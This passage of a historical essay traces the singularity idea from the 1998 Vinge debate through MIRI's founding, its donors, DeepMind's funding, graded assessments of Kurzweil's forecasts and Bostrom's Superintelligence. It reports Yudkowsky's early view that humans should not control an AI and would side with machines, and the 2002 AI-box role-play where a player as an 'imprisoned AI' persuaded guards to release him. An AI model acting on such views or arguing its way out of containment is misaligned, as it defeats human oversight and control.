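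Yudkowsky argued that the change could be sudden. He proposed a "seed AI", a program that could be far less intelligent than a person as long as it could improve its own code. He thought the resulting intelligence explosion could take a fraction of a second. He didn't explain why the improvements would stay easy, the point Hanson had raised.

Vinge's critics did better on whether anyone could know the future after a singularity. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who later wrote the book *Superintelligence*, observed that if nobody could know anything about that future, nobody would have a reason to try to steer it. He thought one could predict a good deal from the goals that people gave the first superintelligence. The physicist Michael Nielsen added that a superintelligence would still have to obey physical laws, such as the one against faster-than-light signals. Hanson complained that the word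 "unknowable" had stopped many bright people from thinking about the subject at all, and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who used it that way.

Vinge did not quite do that, but he softened his claim, saying only that progress after superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. He also described a superhuman mind whose conscious part was no deeper than a person's but whose unconscious intuition was enormously better. Hanson said it was hard to object to the milder wording and asked everyone to focus on the timing.

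They made little progress on the timing. In a message to the list on 16 September, Vinge ranked a very fast takeoff as the most likely outcome. He ranked no singularity at all second, because programmers might never learn to manage very complex software. He suggested watching how engineers built big systems. If they kept designing them line by line, he would bet on failure, but if they turned to unpredictable methods borrowed from biology, the singularity was probably on its way. Modern neural networks, which engineers train on examples, fit the second description quite well.

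Hanson gave up the same day. He wanted a claim that people could test and had assumed that Vinge's concept was specific enough to hold people's attention, but he now decided that Vinge just meant "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Yudkowsky already regarded the singularity as a fact about the world. In a post headed *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, he argued that Vinge had noticed it rather than invented it, so the event itself mattered, not Vinge's idea of it. The exchange continued to circulate among people interested in the subject, and a reprint with fewer contributors appeared in *The Transhumanist Reader* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013).

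### Yudkowsky changes his mind

Yudkowsky turned nineteen during the debate. In his comment he declared that his first allegiance was to the singularity, not to humanity, and that if it came to "Us or Them" he would side with the machines. He shared Vinge's guess of 2005 to 2030, but his T-shirts read "Singularity 2005", which he explained was a target, not a prediction.

He justified this loyalty by arguing that if some things really are good and others bad, a superintelligence will be better than people at finding out which and at acting on what it finds. In his view, if it decided to exterminate humanity, it would have compelling reasons that people would agree with if they were clever enough. He therefore thought it dangerous to impose goals on an AI and advised programmers never to try to control one except with the truth. Vinge said he found this appealing, but he also warned that many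 successful ideologies had combined the claim that something is good with the claim that it is inevitable, whether or not either was true.

According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky then started a mailing list for singularitarians in March 1999 and published "The Plan to Singularity" on 1 January 2000. In February he sent the first message to SL4 (short for "Shock Level Four"), a new list for people who could discuss superintelligence without being shocked by it. On 27 July he and Brian and Sabine Atkins, a couple who shared his aims, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). By September he had declared large parts of "The Plan to Singularity" obsolete.

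At first Yudkowsky wanted the institute to bring the singularity closer, but within about eight months he began to worry that a very intelligent machine might not be benevolent. Timelines Wiki places the full change between 2000 and 2003, when he concluded that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. A machine might understand what people value and still have no reason to care. Bostrom had made the same point in the 1998 debate, imagining a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible. Yudkowsky could have read that objection beside his own comment, but this doesn't prove that it persuaded him.

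He saw the danger as a reason to build a safe AI before somebody else built a dangerous one. The institute's official mission until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and *Creating Friendly AI*, a long document from June 2001, described how one might design it.

Some people on the list suggested that a dangerous AI could be kept locked up. In March 2002 Yudkowsky tested this by playing an imprisoned AI in a typed conversation. Nathan Russell, who played the guard, agreed to release him, and so did a second volunteer in July. Yudkowsky has not published the conversations, so others can't judge which arguments worked or whether they would work on a trained guard with something real at stake.

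### Bill Joy's warning

Most people who heard that the singularity might be dangerous heard it from Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, rather than from this group. His essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" appeared in April 2000 in *Wired*, the technology industry's favourite magazine, and newspapers around the world reported his warning.

Joy traced his worry to a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. Kurzweil gave him part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* to read before publication. One passage described people becoming so dependent on machines that they could no longer switch them off. Joy found it persuasive, then learned that the writer was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people with parcel bombs.

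Joy thought that by 2030 people could build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He feared genetic engineering and nanotechnology as well as robotics, because the products of all three might copy themselves. A nuclear weapon requires rare materials and a large organisation, but a small group might one day need only knowledge to release an engineered disease. He asked scientists to give up some lines of research.

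Joy's essay is a well-documented case of Kurzweil's influence, though it worked against what Kurzweil wanted. The Singularity Institute opened three months after the essay appeared, but the essay cannot have inspired it, because Yudkowsky had already published his plan. Joy also wanted development to stop, whereas the institute wanted to build a safe superintelligence first.

### Recruiting through blogs

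The institute was tiny for its first few years. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that it needed an executive director and bright programmers, and said he planned a book on rationality that might attract them. Tyler Emerson became executive director in 2004, and the institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005.

The book began as posts that Yudkowsky wrote from late 2006 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog about errors in human reasoning. He started the blog with Hanson, whom he had argued with in 1998, though Timelines Wiki names Yudkowsky as the founder. The two resumed their argument there in 2008. Yudkowsky still expected a sudden takeoff, and Hanson still expected a broad and more gradual one. In 2009 Yudkowsky moved his posts to a new site, LessWrong, where any reader could contribute.

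Most of these essays were about probability, self-deception and how to change one's mind. A reader with no interest in AI could enjoy hundreds of pages, and then find the argument about superintelligence written in a style they already trusted. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter*, its director Luke Muehlhauser, who had blogged as lukeprog, openly described LessWrong and the institute's conferences as twelve years of "movement-building" that had created a community of supporters and a pool of possible researchers. In the same issue, the institute thanked a volunteer, Ethan Dickinson, who had discovered rationality through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that Yudkowsky was publishing free online.

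It's difficult to say how many readers came to believe in short timelines because of the blogs, because people who enjoy long essays about superintelligence may have been inclined toward that belief anyway. It's easier to trace how some wealthy readers became donors.

### The Summits and the first large gifts

The first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford University in May 2006, and it became an annual event held in the Bay Area and New York. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, it regularly attracted more than 800 people. Speakers included Kurzweil, Bostrom, Hanson and the philosopher David Chalmers, as well as well-known doubters such as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Unlike the mailing lists, the Summit gave investors a chance to meet researchers in person. In February 2011, *Time* magazine put Kurzweil's date on its cover with the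 headline "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal".

The most important early donor was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the first outside investor in Facebook. From 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006 he matched other people's donations to the institute up to $100,000. He also joined its board of advisers. *Thiel Foundation*, a page on the longevity enthusiasts' website Live Forever Club, reports that he supplied half of a $400,000 matching fund in May 2007, but gives no source.

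Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, came to the institute through Yudkowsky's writing. In the winter of 2010–11, he and another donor, Edwin Evans, offered to match gifts up to $125,000. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, updated in April 2026, gives lifetime totals of $1,627,000 for the Thiel Foundation and $1,631,447 for Tallinn. Tallinn's total includes gifts made after 2013 and matching funds that his offers brought in, so it doesn't show how much he gave early on.

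The institute's tax returns give a better idea of the scale. These figures come from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* and are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Year | Donations | Income from programmes | Sales of assets | Total income | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,000 | $159,000 | $0 | $915,000 | $645,000 |
| 2011 | $664,000 | $282,000 | $0 | $946,000 | $956,000 |
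| 2012 | $1,006,000 | $295,000 | $332,000 | $1,634,000 | $1,314,000 |
| 2013 | $1,329,000 | $1,000 | $366,000 | $1,722,000 | $702,000 |

Programme income, presumably mostly ticket sales and fees, almost disappeared in 2013, the first year after the institute gave up the Summit and its courses on rationality. At its peak, programme income made up about 30% of the total, and donors supplied most of the rest. The institute was small enough that a $100,000 gift from one supporter could pay for about four weeks of its work in 2012, its most expensive year, or nearly two months in 2010.

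### How DeepMind met its first investor

Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis met at University College London, where both were studying how the brain and machines learn. In 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. Legg already knew the singularity circle. His 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, had won a prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch.

Few investors in 2010 wanted to back a company whose stated aim was AGI, but Thiel was one who might. Hassabis and Legg both spoke at that year's Singularity Summit. According to *Genius Makers*, Cade Metz's history of the field, Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel at a party in Thiel's San Francisco house. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, knew that Thiel played, so he asked him why chess is so well balanced and suggested that the reason was the tension between the bishop and the knight. Thiel invited them back to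 explain their business. He and his venture firm, Founders Fund, then became DeepMind's first major investors, putting in about £1.4 million ($2.25 million at the time). Tallinn also invested.

The introduction and the investment are well documented. The story about the bishop and the knight comes from participants' memories of a party, and nobody can show that Thiel would have refused to invest without that conversation. In 2025 *Wired* printed a book extract by the journalist Keach Hagey under the headline "How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution", which greatly overstates the relationship's influence. DeepMind's founders had their own research programme before they met Thiel, and other groups were getting neural networks to work in the same years. Yudkowsky's circle demonstrably shortened the founders' search for money at a time when very few people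 would have listened to them.

Thiel's first investment in DeepMind was larger than all the gifts that MIRI lists from his foundation. MIRI's warnings about superintelligence had helped gather the audience where DeepMind, a company trying to build AGI, found its funding. Thiel eventually turned against the warnings. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* reported that he said in a September 2025 lecture that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wants to stop science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer".

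In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Legg said that he had formed his views around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The book convinced him that computing power and the world's data would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that methods that improve with more of both would become increasingly valuable, and that researchers should work on those. He came to expect an even chance of AGI by about 2028, and he still gave that date in the interview.

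This is stronger evidence of influence than most because Legg names the book, the argument and the decision that followed, but it relies on one man's memory more than twenty years later. Legg also used the curves in his own way, to choose a research strategy. Kurzweil expected scientists to get the software by scanning the brain, while DeepMind became known for programs that learned to play games by trial and error.

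### Google, NASA and the university

By 2009 the singularity had attracted larger sponsors than it had in the Extropians' day. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists and Google create Singularity University to solve big problems* (2009) reported that Kurzweil and Pete Worden, the director of NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley, were creating a new school with Google's sponsorship. Graduate students from ten fields would spend nine weeks on NASA's site learning about one another's subjects and then look for ways to reduce poverty, hunger and pandemics. The planned lecturers included Vint Cerf, one of the inventors of the internet.

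Google gave the school $1.5 million a year, according to Wikipedia's *Singularity University*, and later ended the grant. This was more than the institute's total income in 2010 or 2011. Google could fund a course on fast-moving technology without believing that people will merge with machines in 2045, and NASA mainly contributed Worden's backing and a place to teach. Students did not have to accept Kurzweil's dates, and most of the problems they worked on would have been just as urgent without his predictions. The school was not a conventional university and awarded no degrees.

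In December 2012 Google hired Kurzweil as a director of engineering to work on machine learning and language understanding. The job suited him, since his companies had built reading machines and speech recognition systems. It was much narrower than his vision of the future, but both admirers and critics took the hiring as a sign that Google had adopted that vision. Google certainly did not regard his predictions as an embarrassment, and from then on newspapers could describe the man who had predicted a singularity in 2045 as a Google executive.

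### The sale of a word

On 6 December 2012, eight days before the news of Kurzweil's job, Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Singularity Summit. It also acquired the Singularity Institute's brand and the web address singularity.org, and the institute agreed to find a new name. The first paragraph of the press release credits the institute with founding the Summit, but a passage further down credits Kurzweil and Thiel, which may help explain why later accounts disagree about who founded it.

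The institute put most of the money from the Summit into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team". Asset sales brought the institute $698,000 over 2012 and 2013, though ProPublica does not list the price of the Summit separately from other sales. Muehlhauser wanted to spend much more on research. In November he had brought four people, including Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, to Berkeley for a week to work on a mathematical problem about safe AI, partly to find out whether such problems were tractable. The participants thought their results were worth one to three papers.

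MIRI (2013) announced its new name on 30 January. It said that it had agreed to the change as part of the deal, to avoid confusion with Singularity University. Some readers suspected at the time that the institute was retreating from an embarrassing word, and people have since read the announcement that way. The announcement supports this reading only indirectly. In the institute's market research, researchers had said that they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and they advised a very general one. This explains why the institute chose a name as plain as "Machine Intelligence Research Institute", but it does not prove that the institute would have given up the old name if nobody had offered to buy it.

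Still, the two organizations had different audiences. Singularity University sold courses to managers, investors and officials, for whom "singularity" suggested a future they must not miss. Its plans for an expanded Summit included tracks on energy, medicine, design and entrepreneurship. The institute wanted to hire mathematicians, and the word had become a handicap in recruiting them. Muehlhauser said tactfully that its meaning had "broadened" since 2000. On LessWrong, under the heading *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, a reader welcomed the change more bluntly, saying the word had "pretty much lost its meaning".

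## How well the predicted dates have held up

By 2013, when the Singularity Institute changed its name, people had been predicting dates for human-level machines for more than half a century. Many of those dates had already passed, and others have passed since. Most were too early, though ratings of Kurzweil's accuracy vary widely depending on who grades his predictions.

### Dates that have passed

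In 1958 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but it took until 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that catalogues such statements, counts this one as falsified in 1985. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec was confident that exponential growth in computing would produce machines with humanlike abilities by around 2010.

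I. J. Good made a more careful prediction, that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, so its absence in 2000 does not strictly prove him wrong. If he meant a 60% probability, his squared error is 0.36, where lower is better. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25, and one as certain as Simon's would have scored 1.

Henry Adams's date was the last of these to arrive. His "straight line to infinity" was supposed to come by 2025, and Fisher and Severini add that he eventually applied his law to thought as well as to coal. Adams himself opened the chapter that sets out the law, *A Law of Acceleration*, by warning that "images are not arguments". No measure of progress became infinite in 2025. The Hudson Institute's *Our Singular Century* interprets his prediction more loosely, as the gap between pure thought and the material world closing around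 2025, and concludes that ChatGPT "beat his predictions by a few years". That test is so loose that almost any important invention would probably have passed it.

A list of failed predictions cannot show how often predictions fail. The Archive includes only predictions that have failed or are still open, so it leaves out Kurzweil's forecast that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, which came true in 1997. People who publish dates are also an unusual group. Most of the computer scientists surveyed by the British AI researcher Donald Michie in the 1970s correctly thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, but they are rarely quoted.

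### Kurzweil's grades

Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in detail, which makes his predictions easier to check than those of most forecasters. In January 2010, blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of the 2009 predictions that seemed wrong. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108, of which 89 were entirely correct and 13 "essentially correct", according to *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), a critical article by science journalist John Rennie in IEEE Spectrum. By October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book and rated 115 correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong.

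Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each one on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Nine people took part, and one of them rated all 172. A second group did the same through Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points for good works. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports both sets of results. In 2020, Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions, with 34 volunteers making 3,078 judgments on 105 statements.

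| Grader | Year predicted | Statements | True or nearly | Partly true or undecided | False or nearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 65% |

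Articles that praise Kurzweil's 86% accuracy figure often cite Wikipedia's list of his predictions, so the blogger Dan Luu graded that list in *Futurist predictions* (2022) and found 7% of it accurate.

### Why the scores differ so much

Graders counted 108, 147 and 172 predictions in the same book, which shows that they did not agree on what a prediction was. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of the volunteers explains in the comments on *Assessing Kurzweil* that they marked the first statement false and the second true, so Kurzweil got one of the two right even though roads had not changed. Splitting a prediction into several statements can also lower his score. If three statements depend on a fourth that turns out false, a grader may record four failures where Kurzweil would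 record one.

Kurzweil also counts a prediction as "essentially correct" if he expects it to come true within a year or two. For example, he had expected a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009, and IBM was building one for 2012. He argues that his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries, so a short delay supports his view more than theirs. That is reasonable in an argument about whether something will ever happen, but less so from someone who says that inventors fail because they get the timing wrong, since a two-year delay is a fifth of a ten-year forecast.

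Vague wording allows much of the remaining disagreement. Kurzweil predicted that people would commonly use telephones that translate speech, and he counted the phone apps that appeared in the second half of 2009 as evidence that he was right. Rennie's best example is a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that computers would be so small by 2010 that they would disappear. Taken literally, this was false. If it meant that phones and other small devices would do much of a computer's work, it was already true when he said it, and people in the audience probably had such devices in their pockets.

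People who grade their own predictions know what they meant and can search for examples that fit. In *More on Technological Forecasting Accuracy*, the futurist Andy Hines rated 66% of his forecasts from the 1990s correct and 22% essentially correct. His total of 88% is almost the same as Kurzweil's. Outside graders make different mistakes. They may not know that an obscure product exists, and some may enjoy proving a famous man wrong.

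Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, linked by "body LANs" (small local networks).

| Part of the prediction | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| People typically have | Someone with an office job and several gadgets | Most people |
| At least a dozen computers | Every processor counts, including several in one device | Each device counts once |
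| On and around their bodies | The printer on the desk counts | Only things people wear or carry |
| Linked by body LANs | Some of the devices use Bluetooth or Wi-Fi | The devices form one network around the body |
| Verdict for 2009 | Essentially correct | False |

Kurzweil imagined a person at a desk with a phone, a camera, a music player, a headset, a notebook computer and a printer. He said many of these devices contained more than one computer, and counted "close to a dozen" in total. Because even this generous count fell short, he rated the prediction essentially correct rather than fully correct. Read strictly, the prediction fails on almost every point. IEEE Spectrum asked how many devices other than a phone and its earpiece were networked in any sense. Even today, someone with a phone, a watch, two wireless earbuds and a laptop has only five devices. A grader who gives credit for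 the general trend towards more and smaller devices might choose "weakly false".

The strict reading of that example seems fairer, because the number and the network made the prediction interesting. But strict marking can also fail a prediction that is mostly right. One reader who required every part of a prediction to be right put Kurzweil's accuracy at 10–20%, compared with Armstrong's figure of about half, and admitted that marking each sentence separately would have raised the score.

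### What he got wrong, and what was only late

The 2019 predictions did worse than those for 2009 in an assessment run by the same organiser on the same scale. The volunteers marked half of them plainly false. They were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they marked false. These five were all about virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images and a convincing artificial sense of touch. The volunteers gave their highest mark to the prediction that an underclass would still exist, and their next highest to a more impressive one, that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption and still worry that a database somewhere recorded their every move.

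Kurzweil predicted that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely by 2019. Both predictions came true a few months late, in 2020, because of the pandemic. Video calls had been good enough for years, but people had preferred to meet in person. Technology forecasters often misjudge such preferences, because it is easier to predict what people will be able to do than what they will want to do.

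Some readers think Kurzweil is right about what will happen but expects it too soon. If he is ten years early, most of his predictions for 2019 should be true by 2029. If everything takes twice as long as he expected in 1999, those predictions should come true by 2039, and his predictions for 2029 by 2059. One reader gave the first possibility a 15% chance and the second 25%. A single delay probably does not fit all the predictions. Commenters noticed that those about software, such as live captions, machine translation in conversation and the wide use of neural networks, had mostly come true, if late, while many of those about hardware and the body had failed outright. For instance, carbon nanotubes had not replaced silicon chips.

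These percentages don't show whether Kurzweil is a good forecaster, because nobody else made the same predictions in 1999. Luu also graded other people, and gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, the futurist Patrick Dixon 10% and the economist Bryan Caplan 100%. Caplan earned his score mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions, which is a good way to be right but gives little information about new technology. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but a very poor judge of his own accuracy. That seems fair, given how specific many of his predictions were.

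### Is AI always twenty years away?

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examines when forecasters in general, not just Kurzweil, expected human-level AI. It uses 257 predictions that two researchers at the Singularity Institute had gathered from publications going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, taking the middle of a range or the year with a 50% chance. When a forecaster gave a date only for superintelligence or for something slightly below human level, he used that date unchanged.

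The dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between two experts were common, but many predictions put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. That range included 21 of the 62 predictions that the paper attributes to experts (34%) and 13 of the 33 others (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed had also tended to fall in that range. A popular explanation is that twenty years is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important and far enough away to avoid embarrassment during a career. Armstrong and Sotala called the cluster weak evidence of such a preference, and about two thirds of the experts chose dates outside that range.

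The paper's most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts gave indistinguishable answers, was based on a misread spreadsheet. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) pointed out that the data had no column for expertise. The column used for the comparison recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than, for example, a model or a philosophical argument, so Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Sotala and Armstrong agreed that this was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* includes Armstrong's new figures, which group the predictions by the kind of person who made them.

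| Predictor | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People working directly on AGI expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did. They may know more about it, but people who think AGI is near are also more likely to choose that work, and the figures are consistent with both explanations. The cluster remained after the correction in every group except "others", though the groups are small.

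The original paper also argues, independently of the spreadsheet, that experts make good judgments when they get quick and clear feedback, as chess players do. Someone who predicts AI in twenty years may get no feedback before retiring. How well AI can be predicted also depends on whether it needs "grind", meaning a lot of money and work, or "insight", meaning ideas that nobody has had yet. Managers can estimate fairly well how long grind will take, but nobody knows how to schedule insight. Moravec and others who derive dates from hardware curves assume that grind is enough, usually without showing it.

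In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that dates from 1859, to illustrate that nobody could predict when an insight would come. They thought its age suggested that a proof was probably not imminent. It was proved in November 2026, with the help of AI.

### The Maes–Garreau law

Another theory is that people predict the singularity will come just in time to save them from death. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds into computers, and found that the dates closely matched the years in which the predictors would turn seventy. Kevin Kelly named the pattern the Maes–Garreau law in 2007, after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Maes did not keep the data, so nobody can check her result.

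Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy. Twelve, or 22%, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before expected death to thirty years after, about 18% would have fallen in that range. Sotala had earlier done a count that assumed everyone lives to 80, and found that 31 of 65 predictions fell within the predictor's lifetime and 34 after it.

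AI Impacts later used a different method, comparing people's ages with the number of years they expected to wait for human-level AI. If everyone named the year of their own death, a 30-year-old would say about fifty years and a 70-year-old about ten, and the correlation would be close to −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, which is practically zero. Wishful thinking may still influence some individuals, but the Maes-Garreau law does not describe predictions about human-level AI in general.

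It may hold better for inventions that would directly keep the forecaster alive, as in Kurzweil's case. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year, so anyone who lived until then could, on average, go on living. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, as Luu notes. *By 2032, we will defeat aging* (Gefen, 2026) reports that he gave 2032 in July 2026. Kurzweil was born in 1948, so he would have reached the three dates at 63, 81 and 84. Over twenty-five years, his predicted date has moved twenty-one years later, but each time it has been one he could still hope to live to see. Luu traces part of the original error to rounding, since Kurzweil said life expectancy was growing by almost half a year annually when the American figure was about 0.2 years.

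By contrast, he has not changed his date for human-level AI. In 1999 he chose 2029, then thirty years away. In September 2026, with three years left, he was still holding to it, according to ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), a Hungarian report on his forecast that human intelligence could grow a millionfold by 2045.

### What a missed date is evidence of

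All fifteen predictions of human-level AI that had expired by 2012 failed. Any prediction whose date passes before human-level AI exists must fail, so the record would look the same whether such AI was a year or a century away.

Suppose someone predicted in 1960, 1980, 2000 and 2020 that human-level AI was twenty years away. The 2020 prediction is worthless, because this person would have made it whatever the state of the technology. That is a reason to ignore the forecaster, but it doesn't change the chance of human-level AI by 2040, which has to be estimated from other evidence. The phrase "always twenty years away" describes how some people forecast and gives no information about what present systems can do. The misses do justify wider ranges of dates and less trust in any method that has already failed, such as reading the date of human-level AI directly from a hardware curve.

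Forecasters can also be too cautious. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that John Crox compared the model behind Cotra's 2020 median of 2052, and a related model by Tom Davidson, with what happened between 2020 and 2025. Both had underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing that developers use with improvements in their algorithms. Underestimating this growth makes a predicted date too late.

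Shorter forecasts can be checked sooner. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) covers five areas, including mathematics, video and game design. For each area, it gives an easier task that AI has about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If those probabilities are right, AI should do four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones on average. Scoring was already under way in August, and two AI models did much of it.

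### Where 2029 stands in December 2026

Of Kurzweil's two predictions for 2029, the one about the Turing test is holding up much better than the one about computers doing everything a person can do. In 1999 he predicted frequent reports by 2019 of computers passing the test, though not under rigorous conditions, and routine passes by 2029. The reports arrived about five years late. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) tested GPT-4.5 and an open model from Meta against people in five-minute conversations, with and without instructions to play a particular character. GPT-4.5 passed when given those instructions.

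*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that short Turing tests are too easy to pass. Judges do badly, partly because they have so little time, and developers can tune a system to succeed in a short chat. On this view, passing shows much less than Turing intended, since he wanted the judge to be able to ask about almost any field of human activity.

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, $20,000 that a computer would pass a harder version of the Turing test by the end of 2029. The rules are in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002). Three judges each interview the computer and three people by text for two hours apiece, a total of 24 hours per trial. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least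 two of the people.

The bet is still open. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the question to users of the forecasting site Metaculus, and 525 of them together gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. On a separate question about a long, adversarial test with well-informed judges, the site's median date was May 2029, with a range from late 2026 to late 2033. These forecasts could be wrong, but the median is very close to the date Kurzweil chose in 1999.

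Kurzweil could still lose his bet with Kapor for a reason that has little to do with intelligence: the computer must spend hours inventing a childhood, a job and a family, and developers train their models to be honest. A commenter in the prediction-market discussion *AGI When?* thinks nobody will train an AI to lie so thoroughly, so Kurzweil should lose under a strict reading of the rules unless Kapor concedes. A computer might also reveal itself by knowing too much. Kurzweil prepared for defeat long ago in a film where his computer character fails in 2029 and passes in 2033. He said that his vision would then still be "essentially correct", but Kapor would win the money.

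Kurzweil's broader prediction, that AI will do everything any human being can do, no longer looks extravagant for purely mental work. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If "everything" means everything a person can do at a keyboard, 2029 is a serious possibility. But his words also cover physical work such as nursing and plumbing, and no robot can yet do all of it. Three years is very little time to close that gap, so the prediction as he worded it will probably fail.

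## From "singularity" to "superintelligence", 2014–2021

The Singularity Institute changed its name in 2013. A year later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom also dropped the word "singularity" in a book that brought much the same expectation to universities, foundations and government reports. Bostrom directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and had taken part in the 1998 debate with Vinge. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* calls the book his most visible response to ideas he had met two decades earlier, when he became a transhumanist among people who expected a singularity.

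### What Bostrom kept and what he dropped

The opening chapter of *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) uses the terms intelligence explosion and machine superintelligence in place of "singularity". Bostrom complains that people use "singularity" in many different senses and that it has acquired "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". He repeats Hanson's estimate that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years in industrial society. Another jump of similar size would have it doubling about every two weeks. But Bostrom puts little weight on this pattern and does not derive a date from it. He says that the case for taking superintelligence seriously "need not rely on curve-fitting exercises".

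Bostrom keeps Good's 1965 argument and quotes it at length. Like Vinge, he expects superhuman machines to follow soon after human-level ones, and he compares AI to a train that will probably rush through "Humanville Station" without stopping. He thinks an extremely good or extremely bad outcome is more likely than a middling one. Kurzweil looked forward to merging with the machines, whereas Bostrom's book is mainly about how to avoid the bad outcomes.

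Much of this was familiar to people who had followed Yudkowsky. The AGI researcher Goertzel (2015) wrote in a long review that Yudkowsky had already put forward all of the book's big ideas in blog posts and on mailing lists. The two differed in their audience, with Yudkowsky writing for bright young enthusiasts and Bostrom for "the sober, buttoned-down grown-up world".

*Superintelligence* became a *New York Times* bestseller, and Fisher and Severini list Bill Gates, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Peter Thiel among those who endorsed it. Quillette (2024) credits it, more than any other book, with moving worries about AI from "silly" to "serious". AI was also improving at the time, so it is hard to say how much of this shift the book caused. Goertzel noticed that people who used to tell him AGI might be ten thousand years away now asked whether Google had built it the year before.

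The word "singularity" remained in use. *Pacific Standard* magazine ran a sceptical review of Bostrom under the headline *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All*, and *Quillette* still gives "singularity" as another name for superintelligence.

### A survey in place of a curve

Bostrom had set the curves aside and needed another source of dates, so he and the philosopher Vincent Müller surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* describes the survey. They avoided the terms "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" so that nobody would associate the questions with a particular group. They coined "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They invited 549 people in four groups, and 170 answered, a response rate of 31%.

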